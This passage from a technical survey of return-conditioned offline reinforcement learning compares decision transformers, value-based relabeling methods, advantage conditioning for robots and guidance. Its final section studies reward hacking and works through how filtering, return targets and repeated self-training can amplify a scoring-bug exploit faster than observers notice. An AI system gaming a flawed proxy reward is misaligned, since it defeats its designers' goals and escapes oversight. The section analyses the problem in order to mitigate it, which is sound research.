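The DTs trained on filtered data help show whether poor trajectories are useful. On Robomimic, every trajectory left after filtering is a success, so the return is constant and the DT amounts to ordinary behavioral cloning with a transformer. It succeeded at least as often as the DT trained on everything, which suggests that the failures added nothing. On D4RL, filtering lowered the DT's average from 75.4 to 72.9, which Omori and colleagues take as a sign that the DT can also learn from poor trajectories. The evidence is weak, since most of the drop comes from HalfCheetah medium-expert, where the filtered DT's results varied widely between runs. The feedforward clone also beat the DT by about five points on the same filtered D4RL data, so the transformer's history and return input did not help there.

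### Larger models and many games at once

Poor trajectories appear to be more useful on Atari, with larger networks and far more data. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one model to play 41 games, using 4.1 billion steps from agents at every stage of their training. With 200 million parameters, the model reached 126 percent of human performance, compared with 101 percent for the data. Both figures are averages over the middle half of the games, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

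Unlike a standard DT, the model also predicts returns, as *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains, and it uses these predictions to choose its own target. At each step, Lee and colleagues sampled a target $R$ with probability proportional to

$$P(R\mid \text{history})\;\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\right), \qquad \kappa = 10.$$

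The first factor is larger for returns that are plausible in the current situation, and the second is larger for high returns. Raising the return by a tenth of the possible range multiplies the second factor by about 2.7. Choosing the return this way avoids a fixed target that becomes impossible as the game goes on.

The decision transformer (DT) outscored a plain behavioral clone using the same kind of transformer in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues then kept the best 10 percent of trajectories from each game and trained models with 40 million parameters. Filtering improved the clone, but the DT trained on all the data still beat both the filtered clone and a DT trained on the filtered data.

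This is the main evidence against treating the DT as just a compute-heavy filter. It agrees with the small Atari experiments, where poor trajectories also seemed to help. But Lee and colleagues had enough compute for only one training run per model, and their DT chose a new target at every step, which may explain part of its advantage. Their games also gave rewards throughout play, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about success-or-failure returns.

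In the same study, the DT improved as it grew from 10 to 200 million parameters, while CQL did not improve with size. Lee and colleagues attributed CQL's problem to unstable value updates. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, suspected the image network instead, because return-conditioned models built on the same network had also become worse with size. They made three changes to CQL:

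- They used larger image networks of a type called ResNet.
- The Q-function predicted a probability for each range of returns instead of a single average. With the largest network in this test, that raised the median score from 59.5 to 98.9 percent of human performance.
- They scaled the network's internal features to a fixed length, which made training more stable.

With these changes, CQL improved steadily with size. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues compared it with the multi-game DT on 40 games and two datasets. The poorer one contained only the first fifth of each agent's training:

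| Data | Average in the data | DT | Scaled CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Whole of training | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |

On the fuller dataset, CQL and the DT performed about equally, although CQL had 80 million parameters and the DT had 200 million. On the poorer dataset, CQL scored 2.5 times as high as the DT, which fell below the average of its training data. The poorer dataset contains few good trajectories to imitate, so a method that can join useful pieces of different games has an advantage. These results come from single training runs, and the two methods used different image networks. The main comparison included plain cloning but not filtered cloning.

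The pretraining results reversed in a similar way. When Lee and colleagues gave each model 1 percent of the usual data for five new games, the DT adapted best. In the later study, scaled CQL adapted better than the DT.

The benefit of a larger DT may depend on how much training data it has. Bhargava and colleagues trained a separate DT on each of four Atari games. Using five times as much data multiplied the average score by 2.5, but increasing the number of layers from 6 to 64 brought no consistent gain. Breakout accounts for about two thirds of that average because its normalized scores are much higher than the other games'. The researchers recommend collecting more data before enlarging the model.

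## Can value estimates repair return conditioning?

A decision transformer (DT) labels each recorded action with the return that followed it in one trajectory. That return also depends on luck and later decisions, so a good action followed by a mistake gets a low label, and a reckless action that happened to succeed gets a high one. A value estimate can give a better label because it averages over many possible continuations. But the policy then depends on a learned estimate, which return conditioning was supposed to avoid.

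*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups the published repairs by the problem they address, including luck, stitching and the move to online training. Luck and stitching need different corrections because averaging outcomes removes the effect of luck but does not join parts of different trajectories.

### Averaging out luck

ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of a group of similar trajectories. Knowing a trajectory's group must not help predict how the environment responds to an action. For example, a group can contain all the gambles, won and lost, but not just the winning ones, because membership would then reveal that the gamble wins.

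The method has three steps:

1. A clustering network reads a trajectory $\tau$ and assigns it to a group $I(\tau)$. Another network tries to predict the next state from the history and the group, and training pushes the clustering network to make those predictions worse.
2. A third network learns the average return of each group.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the recorded returns.

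The clustering network minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\beta_{\text{act}}\log p_\theta(a_t\mid s_t, I(\tau)) + \beta_{\text{adv}}\log p_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t,I(\tau))\big],$$

where $\beta_{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ weight the two terms. If the second term stood alone, the network could put every trajectory into one group, which would reveal nothing about luck. The first term favors groups that help predict actions, so it separates different kinds of behavior.

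In the earlier example, a rare good action earns 1 point with probability 0.9, and a common poor one earns 1 point with probability 0.1. No target return made the policy choose the good action reliably. With perfect groups, ESPER labels every good action 0.9 and every poor one 0.1, regardless of what each actually earned. The policy then chooses the good action every time when given a target of 0.9.

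ESPER's best averages were 1.00 on the gambling problem, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) matched it on the gambling problem but did worse on the two games. In 2048, ESPER's win rate varied between 30 and 80 percent depending on the target. Paster and colleagues also trained several versions of ESPER on the gambling problem and found that those whose groups helped predict the next state performed worse, as the theory implies.

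ESPER needs a good model of the environment, because a weak predictor can't detect that a group contains information about luck. The adversarial training is also sensitive to its settings, and the same data allow many different groupings. The return network also takes a segment's first state and action as inputs, so it resembles a Q-function for the group's behavior. But ESPER has no Bellman update to carry value from one group to another. The maze has no luck for ESPER to remove, so the good first move in recordings 1–4 can keep its label of −2.

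### Relabeling returns with learned values

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, correct that kind of label. Their method (QDT) first trains CQL, then goes through each trajectory from the end to the beginning and computes new labels:

$$R_t = r_t + \max\big(R_{t+1},\, \hat V(s_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $\hat V$ is CQL's estimate of a state's value, and the label after the last step is 0. Each label uses the return from the recorded continuation unless CQL's estimate is higher. An ordinary DT then trains on the relabeled data.

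In the maze, the correct values are 9 at the Junction and 8 at the Start. The move into the Dead end keeps its label of −1, but the label on the move before it, from the Start to the Junction, changes from −2 to $-1 + 9 = 8$. A policy that sees only the current room can now follow a target of 8 to the Junction, where it chooses the Exit because the remaining target is 9.

A policy with memory has a harder task. QDT recomputes the earlier returns in each input sequence from the latest label to keep them consistent. When the network trains on the Dead end move, its input therefore contains returns of −2 at the Start and −1 at the Junction. During the test, the returns along the same path are 8 and 9, a combination that no training sequence contains. *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) attributes QDT's mixed results to mismatches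 between training and test returns.

QDT improved on the DT in mazes with a sparse reward, but the way it handled discounting mattered:

| Maze2D task | CQL | DT | QDT | QDT with discounted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

CQL used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted for 37 percent of its size. The recorded returns had no discount, so they often exceeded CQL's values, and taking the larger of the two left them unchanged. Discounting both removed this problem, although the large maze needed a factor of 0.999. Yamagata and colleagues chose such settings with access to the environment, which a purely offline user lacks.

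The maximum also makes QDT vulnerable to overestimates, since it discards values that are too low but keeps those that are too high. On Walker2d medium-replay data with all reward delayed to the end, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and QDT scored 29.6 compared with 51.6 for the DT. Increasing CQL's pessimism weight from 5 to 100 raised QDT's score to 46.9. Yamagata and colleagues traced the gap between QDT and the DT to the overestimates, though its size is uncertain because scores varied by 14 to 25 points between runs.

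### Learning the best available target

Liu and colleagues found a way to stitch without a Q-function, at least in deterministic environments. Their method, reinforced RCSL, trains a return-conditioned policy and a separate function $f^*(s,h)$ for the highest return-to-go recorded from state $s$ at step $h$. At every step, the method conditions the policy on $f^*(s,h)$ instead of on the old target minus the latest reward. The policy can therefore switch to a better trajectory whenever it reaches a state on that trajectory.

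Liu and colleagues prove that the ideal version does at least as well as return conditioning with any consistently updated target. The proof assumes that a policy obtains exactly the return it is conditioned on, which is generally true only without randomness. In the earlier choice between a steady 0.9 and a gamble, $f^*$ is 1, so the policy always gambles, whereas a fixed target of 0.9 would have avoided the gamble. They acknowledge that their method can fail in random environments.

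With limited data, the loss compared with the ideal stitched policy is at most of order

$$H^2\,\frac{c^*}{\tilde c}\left[\sqrt{\delta_{\text{approx}}} + \left(\frac{c^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4}\right].$$

$N$ is the number of trajectories, $H$ is their length and $\Pi$ is a finite set of policies. The other quantities express the assumptions:

- From every state that the stitched policy needs, the best recorded return must occur with probability at least $\tilde c$.
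- The stitched policy may visit a state at most $c^*$ times as often as the data do.
- The constant $c$ limits how much the policies' log-probabilities can differ, and $\delta_{\text{approx}}$ is the error of the best policy in $\Pi$.

Halving the term that contains $N$ takes 16 times as much data, as with ordinary return conditioning. The dataset must also contain the best return from each state. Suppose there are 100 states and ten steps, the rarest state makes up 1 percent of visits at its step, and the best return follows a tenth of those visits. About 11,500 trajectories would then be enough to include every best return with 99 percent probability.

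For large state spaces, a network has to estimate $f^*$. An expectile, which minimizes the lopsided squared error used in implicit Q-learning, can be a return that never occurred. At the Junction, the recorded returns-to-go are −1 and 9, and their 0.9 expectile is 7.18. Their 0.9 quantile is 9, which did occur, and conditioning on it selects the Exit move. Liu and colleagues therefore favor quantiles in theory. They prove that with enough data and a high enough quantile, the method recovers the best stitched policy when the environment is deterministic and no two actions in a state have equal returns.

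The D4RL results suggest that the learned target mainly reduces the need for tuning. With three fixed targets, each a set percentage of the range between random and expert performance, the feedforward return-conditioned policy RvS averaged 54.5, 58.2 and 55.9 over nine locomotion datasets. It averaged 66.9 with the quantile target and 65.3 with the expectile target. Choosing the best of the three fixed targets for each dataset would have given 65.2. The learned target came close to that without test runs, but the choice of quantile still mattered, with averages ranging from 62.1 to 69.3 for quantiles from 0.9 to 0.999.

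A single estimate of $f^*$ is not enough in the maze. The highest return recorded from the Start is 6, so the policy still takes the long way. Liu and colleagues' multi-step version relabels the data with

$$g_h \leftarrow r_h + \max\big(f^*(s_{h+1},h+1),\, g_{h+1}\big),$$

recomputes $f^*$ and repeats. If we ignore step numbers, so that the Junction counts as the same state in every recording, one pass raises the label of "Start, right" to 8. After $H-1$ passes in a deterministic environment, the policy is as good as any that uses only recorded actions.

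The basic method is still pure supervised learning, because both networks predict quantities that the recordings contain. The multi-step version is harder to describe that way, because its passes carry value backward from successor states, as the sweeps of Q-learning did in the maze, and its formula is QDT's with $f^*$ in place of $\hat V$. Liu and colleagues nevertheless distinguish it from dynamic programming because each pass uses only returns established by the previous one.

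A user who can run the policy a few times can also tune the target directly. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, to the relation between requested and obtained returns. The policy takes targets for both reward and safety cost, and the method searches for better targets while keeping the predicted cost below a limit. Under assumptions that include a nearly deterministic environment, they prove that the search finds nearly optimal targets and stays safe with high probability. The policy doesn't change, so the method can correct a badly chosen target but cannot teach the policy new behavior.

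### Putting a Q-function into the loss

The Q-value regularized transformer (QT), by Hu and colleagues, keeps the recorded returns and adds a value term to the DT's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DT}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(\tau))\big],\qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}.$$

This is the idea behind TD3+BC with a return-conditioned transformer as the policy. The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly the Q-function pulls the policy away from the recorded actions. The Q-function's training target is the sum of the recorded rewards over several steps plus the lower of two networks' estimates for the state reached after them. Late rewards therefore reach early actions in fewer updates, but the demonstrator's mistakes within those steps also affect the estimate.

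The trained policy uses the Q-function again when it acts. It generates one action for each of several target returns, and the program executes the action with the highest Q-value. The user therefore has to supply a range of targets but does not need to find the best one.

Hu and colleagues state a theorem that the policy minimizing this loss is never worse than the behavior policy and never takes an unrecorded action. Their squared-error loss does not ensure that the policy avoids unrecorded actions. At the Junction, the recorded headings of 90 and 0 degrees average to 60, so even the imitation term alone is lowest at 60 degrees, a heading that no one recorded. The theorem is weak support for QT's safety, and the main evidence for QT is its scores. Across nine locomotion datasets it averaged 89.8, compared with 75.3 for TD3+BC, using three trained models with ten test episodes each.

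Liu and colleagues ran a comparison that helps separate the benefit of a better target from that of a Q-function. They gave a DT their learned target, then added QT's value-based policy training. These are average scores for nine locomotion datasets and three AntMaze datasets, with quantile estimates of the target:

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| DT | 74.7 | 37.4 |
| DT with learned target | 76.4 | 45.7 |
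| DT with learned target and Q-value term | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| QT | 89.8 | 84.2 |

The learned target added about 2 points on locomotion and 8 on AntMaze, and the Q-value term added another 9 and 32. On the medium-sized maze in this group, the first three methods scored 0, 3 and 48. The provable form of stitching thus contributed little on the task that most needed stitching, where nearly all of the gain came with the Q-function.

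These results don't show whether return conditioning still helps once a Q-function is available. Testing this would require training the same transformer with the value term but without the return input. TD3+BC has no return input, but it also uses a different network, so its lower score could be due to the network instead.

Value errors can also affect behavior in more ways in QT than in QDT. In QDT, an overestimate can give a bad action a high label, but the policy still learns by imitating recorded actions. In QT, the same error can train the policy to favor an unrecorded action and then make the program choose it at test time.

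### Conditioning on advantage

Instead of asking for a high total, a user can ask for actions that are better than usual in the current state. The advantage $A^\beta(s,a) = Q^\beta(s,a) - V^\beta(s)$ measures how much better an action is than the behavior policy's average there. Suppose a program labels recorded actions + or −, with actions of higher advantage more likely to get a +. A policy trained on these labels and asked for + follows Bayes' rule:

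$$\pi(a\mid s,+) = \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(+\mid s,a)}{P(+\mid s)}.$$

The behavior policy's average advantage is zero by definition, so the new policy's average advantage in a state is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s,+)\,A^\beta(s,a) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\big(P(+\mid s,a),\,A^\beta(s,a)\big)}{P(+\mid s)}.$$

The labels don't have to be perfect. The covariance is positive if better actions are labeled + more often, and zero if the labels carry no information.

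To see what this does to a whole episode, write each advantage as the expected value of $r_t + V^\beta(s_{t+1}) - V^\beta(s_t)$. When we add these up, every intermediate $V^\beta$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^\beta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If the new policy's actions have an average advantage of at least zero in every state it reaches, its return is at least as high as the behavior policy's, even if no recorded trajectory has a high total return.

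The example with the rich and poor rooms shows how much this can help. The recorded agent usually left the rich room almost at once, but staying has a positive advantage in both rooms. A policy conditioned on + therefore stays for all 19 steps, although the agent does so in almost none of the recordings.

At the start, however, the new policy chooses the poor room. Under the behavior policy, the poor room is worth 0.5 points and the rich room only 0.11, because the recorded agent leaves the rich room quickly. The new policy therefore earns 9.5 points, far above the recorded average of about 0.3 but half of the possible 19. A second round would evaluate the new policy, under which the rich room is worth 19 points, and switch to the rich room. A single round of advantage conditioning has the same limitation as one-step policy improvement.

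The result depends on how the program estimates the advantage. RCP-A, an early method by Kumar, Peng and Levine, used the return of a single trajectory, so it gave the good first move in the maze a negative label. If the program instead evaluates the cloned maze policy with Bellman updates, going right from the Start has an advantage of 1.33 and going up has an advantage of −0.67. Going right then gets a +, and the policy finds the eight-point route.

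### Labels for real robots

In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence used advantage conditioning to control robots with π*0.6, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The system learns to score the robot's situation, compares scores from different moments and converts the difference into a positive or negative label. It adds this label to the instruction as text, such as "Advantage: positive." During operation, the user always supplies the positive label.

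Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALIGN* that this design can lose information at two points. When the difference between the scores is close to the threshold, a small error in either one can flip the label. Even a correct label may have little effect, because it must pass through the language part of the model before reaching the part that generates movements.

Their own system, ALIGN, predicts the label directly from two camera frames. They train the predictor on ordinary demonstrations to recognize whether one frame comes more than 30 frames after another. For each moment in the robot data, the predictor compares the current frame with the one 50 frames earlier. A positive label means the task seems to have moved forward.

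This measures recent progress, not true advantage, which depends on what the next action leads to. Wang and colleagues say that they don't measure calibrated advantage. The improvement guarantee therefore applies only to the extent that progress over the last 50 frames correlates with good current actions.

To make the label harder to ignore, ALIGN feeds it into every layer of the movement generator, where it scales and shifts the internal signals. The early return-conditioned networks used a similar remedy when they multiplied the command with other signals. Wang and colleagues tested the parts on two real tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key. For each task they mixed 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 that contained deliberate retries. The table gives success rates in percent over 30 trials:

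| Training method | How the label enters | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, ordinary demonstrations only | no label | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| Cloning, all demonstrations | no label | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| Labels in the style of π*0.6 | text | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| ALIGN's labels | text | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| ALIGN's labels | every layer | 90.0 | 56.7 |

The π*0.6 row comes from a reconstruction of its labeling method on this small dataset, not from Physical Intelligence's own system. On separate recordings with hand-marked mistakes, ALIGN's predictor recognized 79 percent of the useful frames in the bowl task, compared with 71 percent for the π*0.6-style labels. Both were right about 98 percent of the time when they labeled a frame positive, so they differed mainly in how much useful behavior they wrongly marked as negative.

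The full system's lead over cloning is large on both tasks. Each part's contribution is less certain, because a success rate of 50 percent over 30 trials has a standard error of about 9 points, and the last step in the table is a gain of six successes with the bowls and five with the key. Wang and colleagues also do not claim that better labels and better use of them each improve success independently. Their main comparison lacks a clone trained only on positively labeled frames, so it does not show whether the negative examples were useful.

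### Guidance strength as a control

A policy that can act with or without a label offers another way to strengthen the label's effect. Image generators use a technique called classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between a model's output with a prompt and without one. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, connect this technique to policy improvement. For a policy, guidance of strength $w$ takes the form

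$$\pi_w(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s,+)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}\right)^{w} \;\propto\; \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,P(+\mid s,a)^w,$$

where the last step follows from Bayes' rule. At $w = 0$ this is cloning, and at $w = 1$ it is ordinary conditioning. Larger values go beyond both without retraining. If + means a return of 1 in the earlier example with a rare good action and a common poor one, the effect is easy to calculate:

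| Guidance strength $w$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good action | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Average return | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Ordinary conditioning could not get past 0.5 because the poor action was so common. Stronger guidance overcomes the difference in frequency using the same data and labels. Frans and colleagues found that performance on offline RL tasks rose reliably with guidance strength. Their method can work without a separate value function and improved on goal-conditioned cloning across the tasks they tested. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) extends the same kind of control to policies trained online.

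Even without a value network, the two policies together contain an estimate of an action's value, because when + means success, the ratio in the formula equals the action's chance of success divided by the average chance in that state. Guidance amplifies errors in that estimate. If the networks overstate an action's ratio by a factor of two, a strength of 3 gives the action eight times too much weight relative to the others. In the choice between the steady 0.9 and the gamble, if + means a return of 1, only the gamble is ever labeled +, so the policy gambles at $w = 1$ and at every higher strength.

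## Does training by imitation remove the pressure to exploit a flawed reward?

Every improvement on plain cloning moves the policy toward behavior with a high recorded reward. This helps only if the recorded reward measures what the designer wants. Often it is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for that goal, and a policy can score well on it in ways that defeat its purpose. For example, one learner in a boat-racing game spun in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track.

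Behavioral cloning does not use rewards, so nothing in its training favors exploiting a flawed one. Filtered cloning and decision transformers train with nearly the same loss, but the reward determines which behavior they imitate, so a flawed reward can favor an exploit.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of two reward functions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the proxy reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

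$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score and makes the real result worse.

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2. A proxy that omits only the kitchen is harmless if the robot always follows a fixed plan, but hackable if the robot can also choose at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 on average but scores 0.5, while cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1.

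Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them values all policies equally. Nearly every imperfect reward is therefore hackable, but training may never reach a policy that exploits the flaw. Skalse and colleagues name imitation learning as one possible alternative to maximizing a reward.

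*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) describes this policy as the behavior the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behavior that supplied the data for learning it. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

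In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, which normally goes with short commutes. Optimizing it produces autonomous cars that block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move. For a method that learns from recordings, a natural reference policy is the behavior policy that produced them. With that reference, a policy that sometimes exploits a bug but still does better than the demonstrators is not reward hacking by this definition.

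### The argument for imitation

The case for imitation rests on two premises:

- A policy trained by imitation behaves like the demonstrators.
- The demonstrators rarely or never exploited the reward.

If the demonstrators rarely or never exploit the reward and the policy copies them faithfully, the policy will rarely or never exploit it either. Demonstrations can also reflect preferences that the reward omits. People who tidy a room avoid knocking over vases, so a policy that copies them faithfully will too, even if the reward has no penalty for breaking them.

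A good clone behaves like its demonstrator in familiar states. Under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues, the probability that a clone and a consistent expert disagree at any point in an episode shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. If they disagree in 2 percent of episodes, the clone can exploit the reward in at most 2 percentage points more episodes than the expert. In unfamiliar states a clone has no demonstrations to copy, so a robot that drifts too close to the vase may break it. But the cloning loss doesn't train the robot to break vases whenever that would raise the score.

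A cloned policy can also combine actions from its training data into a trajectory that no demonstrator followed. The cloned maze policy took the eight-point route in two of nine episodes, although no recording contained it. A policy that sees only the current state could assemble an exploit in the same way, from steps that demonstrators took on different occasions. This would happen by chance, at a rate determined by how common those steps are.

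The demonstrators may have exploited the reward themselves, depending on who they were. Many benchmark datasets come from RL agents trained on the same reward that the log records. If such an agent learned to exploit a bug late in training, the highest-scoring part of the log may consist almost entirely of that exploit.

The argument also assumes that nothing between the recordings and the finished policy favors high scores. The cloning loss doesn't, but filtering the recordings, conditioning on a high return and keeping whichever trained version scores best all do. The optimization pressure each of these adds is how far it shifts behavior toward whatever the proxy scores highly.

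### One thousand recordings of a game with a bug

Suppose a log contains 1,000 episodes of a game. Ten exploit a scoring bug and score 100, 90 honest ones score 90, and 900 honest ones score 50. To the designer, an honest episode is worth its score and an exploit is worth nothing. The score and the true reward have a correlation of 0.68 over these episodes, so the score is a reasonable proxy by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues. If luck plays no part and every policy fits its training data perfectly, the methods produce these results:

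| Method | Episodes that exploit | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 1% | 54.1 | 53.1 |
| Cloning the top tenth | 10% | 91 | 81 |
| Asking for 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Asking for 90 | 0% | 90 | 90 |

Filtering makes exploits ten times as common, but it also removes the mediocre episodes, so the true reward rises from 53.1 to 81. Conditioning on a score of 100 produces a policy that only exploits, because only exploits scored 100 in the log. Conditioning on 90 gives the best result, but a user who sees only the scores has no reason to choose 90 when some episodes reached 100.

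A stricter filter eventually does as much harm as asking for 100:

| Share of episodes kept | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that exploit | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Average score | 54.1 | 70.5 | 91 | 92 | 95 | 100 |
| Average true reward | 53.1 | 65.5 | 81 | 72 | 45 | 0 |

The average score and the average true reward both rise at first, then the true reward collapses while the score keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in reinforcement learning. Here it arises from supervised learning alone, without a Q-function or any new trials.

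### How much one round of selection can do

The damage from a single filter has a simple limit. Suppose exploits make up a share $p$ of the recordings, and the filter keeps a fraction $\alpha$. Even if the filter keeps every exploit, their share of what remains is

$$P(\text{exploit}\mid\text{kept}) = \frac{P(\text{exploit and kept})}{\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{p}{\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 10 percent, which the example reaches because every exploit scores above every honest episode. The limit holds for any behavior and any reward, so the designer can apply it without knowing what the exploit is. Filtering cannot add an exploit that is absent from the recordings. Once $p$ is as large as $\alpha$, the limit is at least 100 percent and no longer restricts anything.

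Asking for a return is also a way of selecting recordings. By Bayes' rule, the share of exploits among episodes with return $g$ is

$$P(\text{exploit}\mid g) = \frac{p\;P(g\mid\text{exploit})}{P(g)} \;\le\; \frac{p}{P(g)}.$$

A return of 100 occurs in 1 percent of the recordings, so the limit for that target is 100 percent. A return of 90 occurs in 9 percent, so the limit for that target is about 11 percent. The denominator $P(g)$ is the return coverage that Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee requires. A common target therefore makes return conditioning more reliable and limits how much it can amplify an exploit. A target above every recorded return has no such limit, because the policy's behavior depends on how the network extrapolates.

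Choosing among policies by score also adds pressure to exploit a flawed reward, even when each policy is a plain clone. If each of 40 policies independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploiting the reward, and the user keeps the one that scores best, the chance of keeping an exploiting policy is up to 4 percent.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a safety method that deliberately limits selection (summarized in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies the idea to recorded demonstrations by imitating only the top fraction $q$ of them, which is filtered cloning.

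A quantilizer chooses any action at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. For any harm $c(a) \ge 0$ that the utility function omits, the expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, or ten times when $q = 0.1$. This bound is acceptable if the demonstrators cause little harm on average, but not if one demonstration in a thousand is a catastrophe.

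Carey also states a guarantee for the true reward. Suppose that the proxy never underrates an action, and that it overrates the demonstrations by at most $k$ points on average. Then

$$\text{average true reward} \;\ge\; \text{average proxy reward} - \frac{k}{q}.$$

In the game, ten episodes in a thousand are overrated by 100 points, so $k = 1$. For the top tenth, the guarantee is $91 - 10 = 81$, which equals the true average in the table. A designer who could not recognize the exploits but knew that $k$ was at most 1 could calculate this guarantee for each filter and would choose to keep the top tenth. *When to use quantilization* argues informally that $k$ should be small, because teachers may leave some failures out of a reward but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

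The guarantee fails if the proxy can also underrate behavior. Suppose the 900 ordinary players take precautions worth 10 points each that the score doesn't count, and the top 100 cause 90 points of unrecorded harm each. The errors cancel, so the score is right on average across the whole log. Cloning everything gives a true reward of 54.1, while cloning the top tenth gives 1. Carey proves that when errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

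### What happens when selection repeats

The limit $p/\alpha$ applies to one round of selection. Suppose the policy cloned from the top tenth plays 1,000 new episodes. It exploits the bug in about 100 of them, scoring 100, and scores 90 in the other 900. The top tenth of these episodes contains only exploits, so the next clone always exploits the bug.

After $m$ rounds the limit is $p/\alpha^m$, which reaches 100 percent after two rounds in this case. If the chance of an exploit starts at one in a million, six rounds of keeping the top tenth could raise it to 100 percent. A single dataset would need about a million episodes to contain one such exploit. Repeated selection can reach the exploit with much smaller batches if an early batch happens to contain it or the policy's errors produce something close to it.

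Upside-down RL is designed to retrain on its own best episodes. An online decision transformer first trains on a fixed dataset, then acts, stores its new episodes in a buffer and continues training on them. Both use a supervised loss in every round.

It is tempting to blame the change on the policy imitating itself, but self-imitation has no preferred direction. If a policy trains on its own unselected episodes, the average gradient of their log-probability is

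$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau \nabla\pi(\tau) = \nabla \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A policy that exploits in 1 percent of its episodes would, on average, keep exploiting at that rate. The shift toward exploits comes from using the environment's rewards to choose which episodes to keep or which return to condition on.

The more slowly an exploit spreads, the more time people have to notice it and step in. Suppose a method always imitates the top 5 percent of its last 10,000 episodes, and one of them happens to contain an exploit that earns a record score. That episode is one of the 500 that the next policy imitates, so the policy uses the exploit 0.2 percent of the time. If each round uses 10,000 fresh episodes, the share rises to 4 percent, 80 percent and 100 percent over the next three rounds. An observer who checked a hundred episodes per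 round would probably miss the exploit after the first retraining and see about four cases after the second.

A real network might change faster than this calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that the network matches the frequencies in its buffer and that the program computes the target from those frequencies. If the network set its own target instead, a single extreme score could lead it to treat much higher returns as normal. A capable model might also learn the trick from one example or a written description and apply it widely.

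The designer might slow the spread by reserving half of each training set for the original recordings. A policy cloned from this mixture then exploits about half the time, even if all the new episodes are exploits. This does not help a return-conditioned policy, because a target return of 100 still leads it to imitate the exploits in the mixture.

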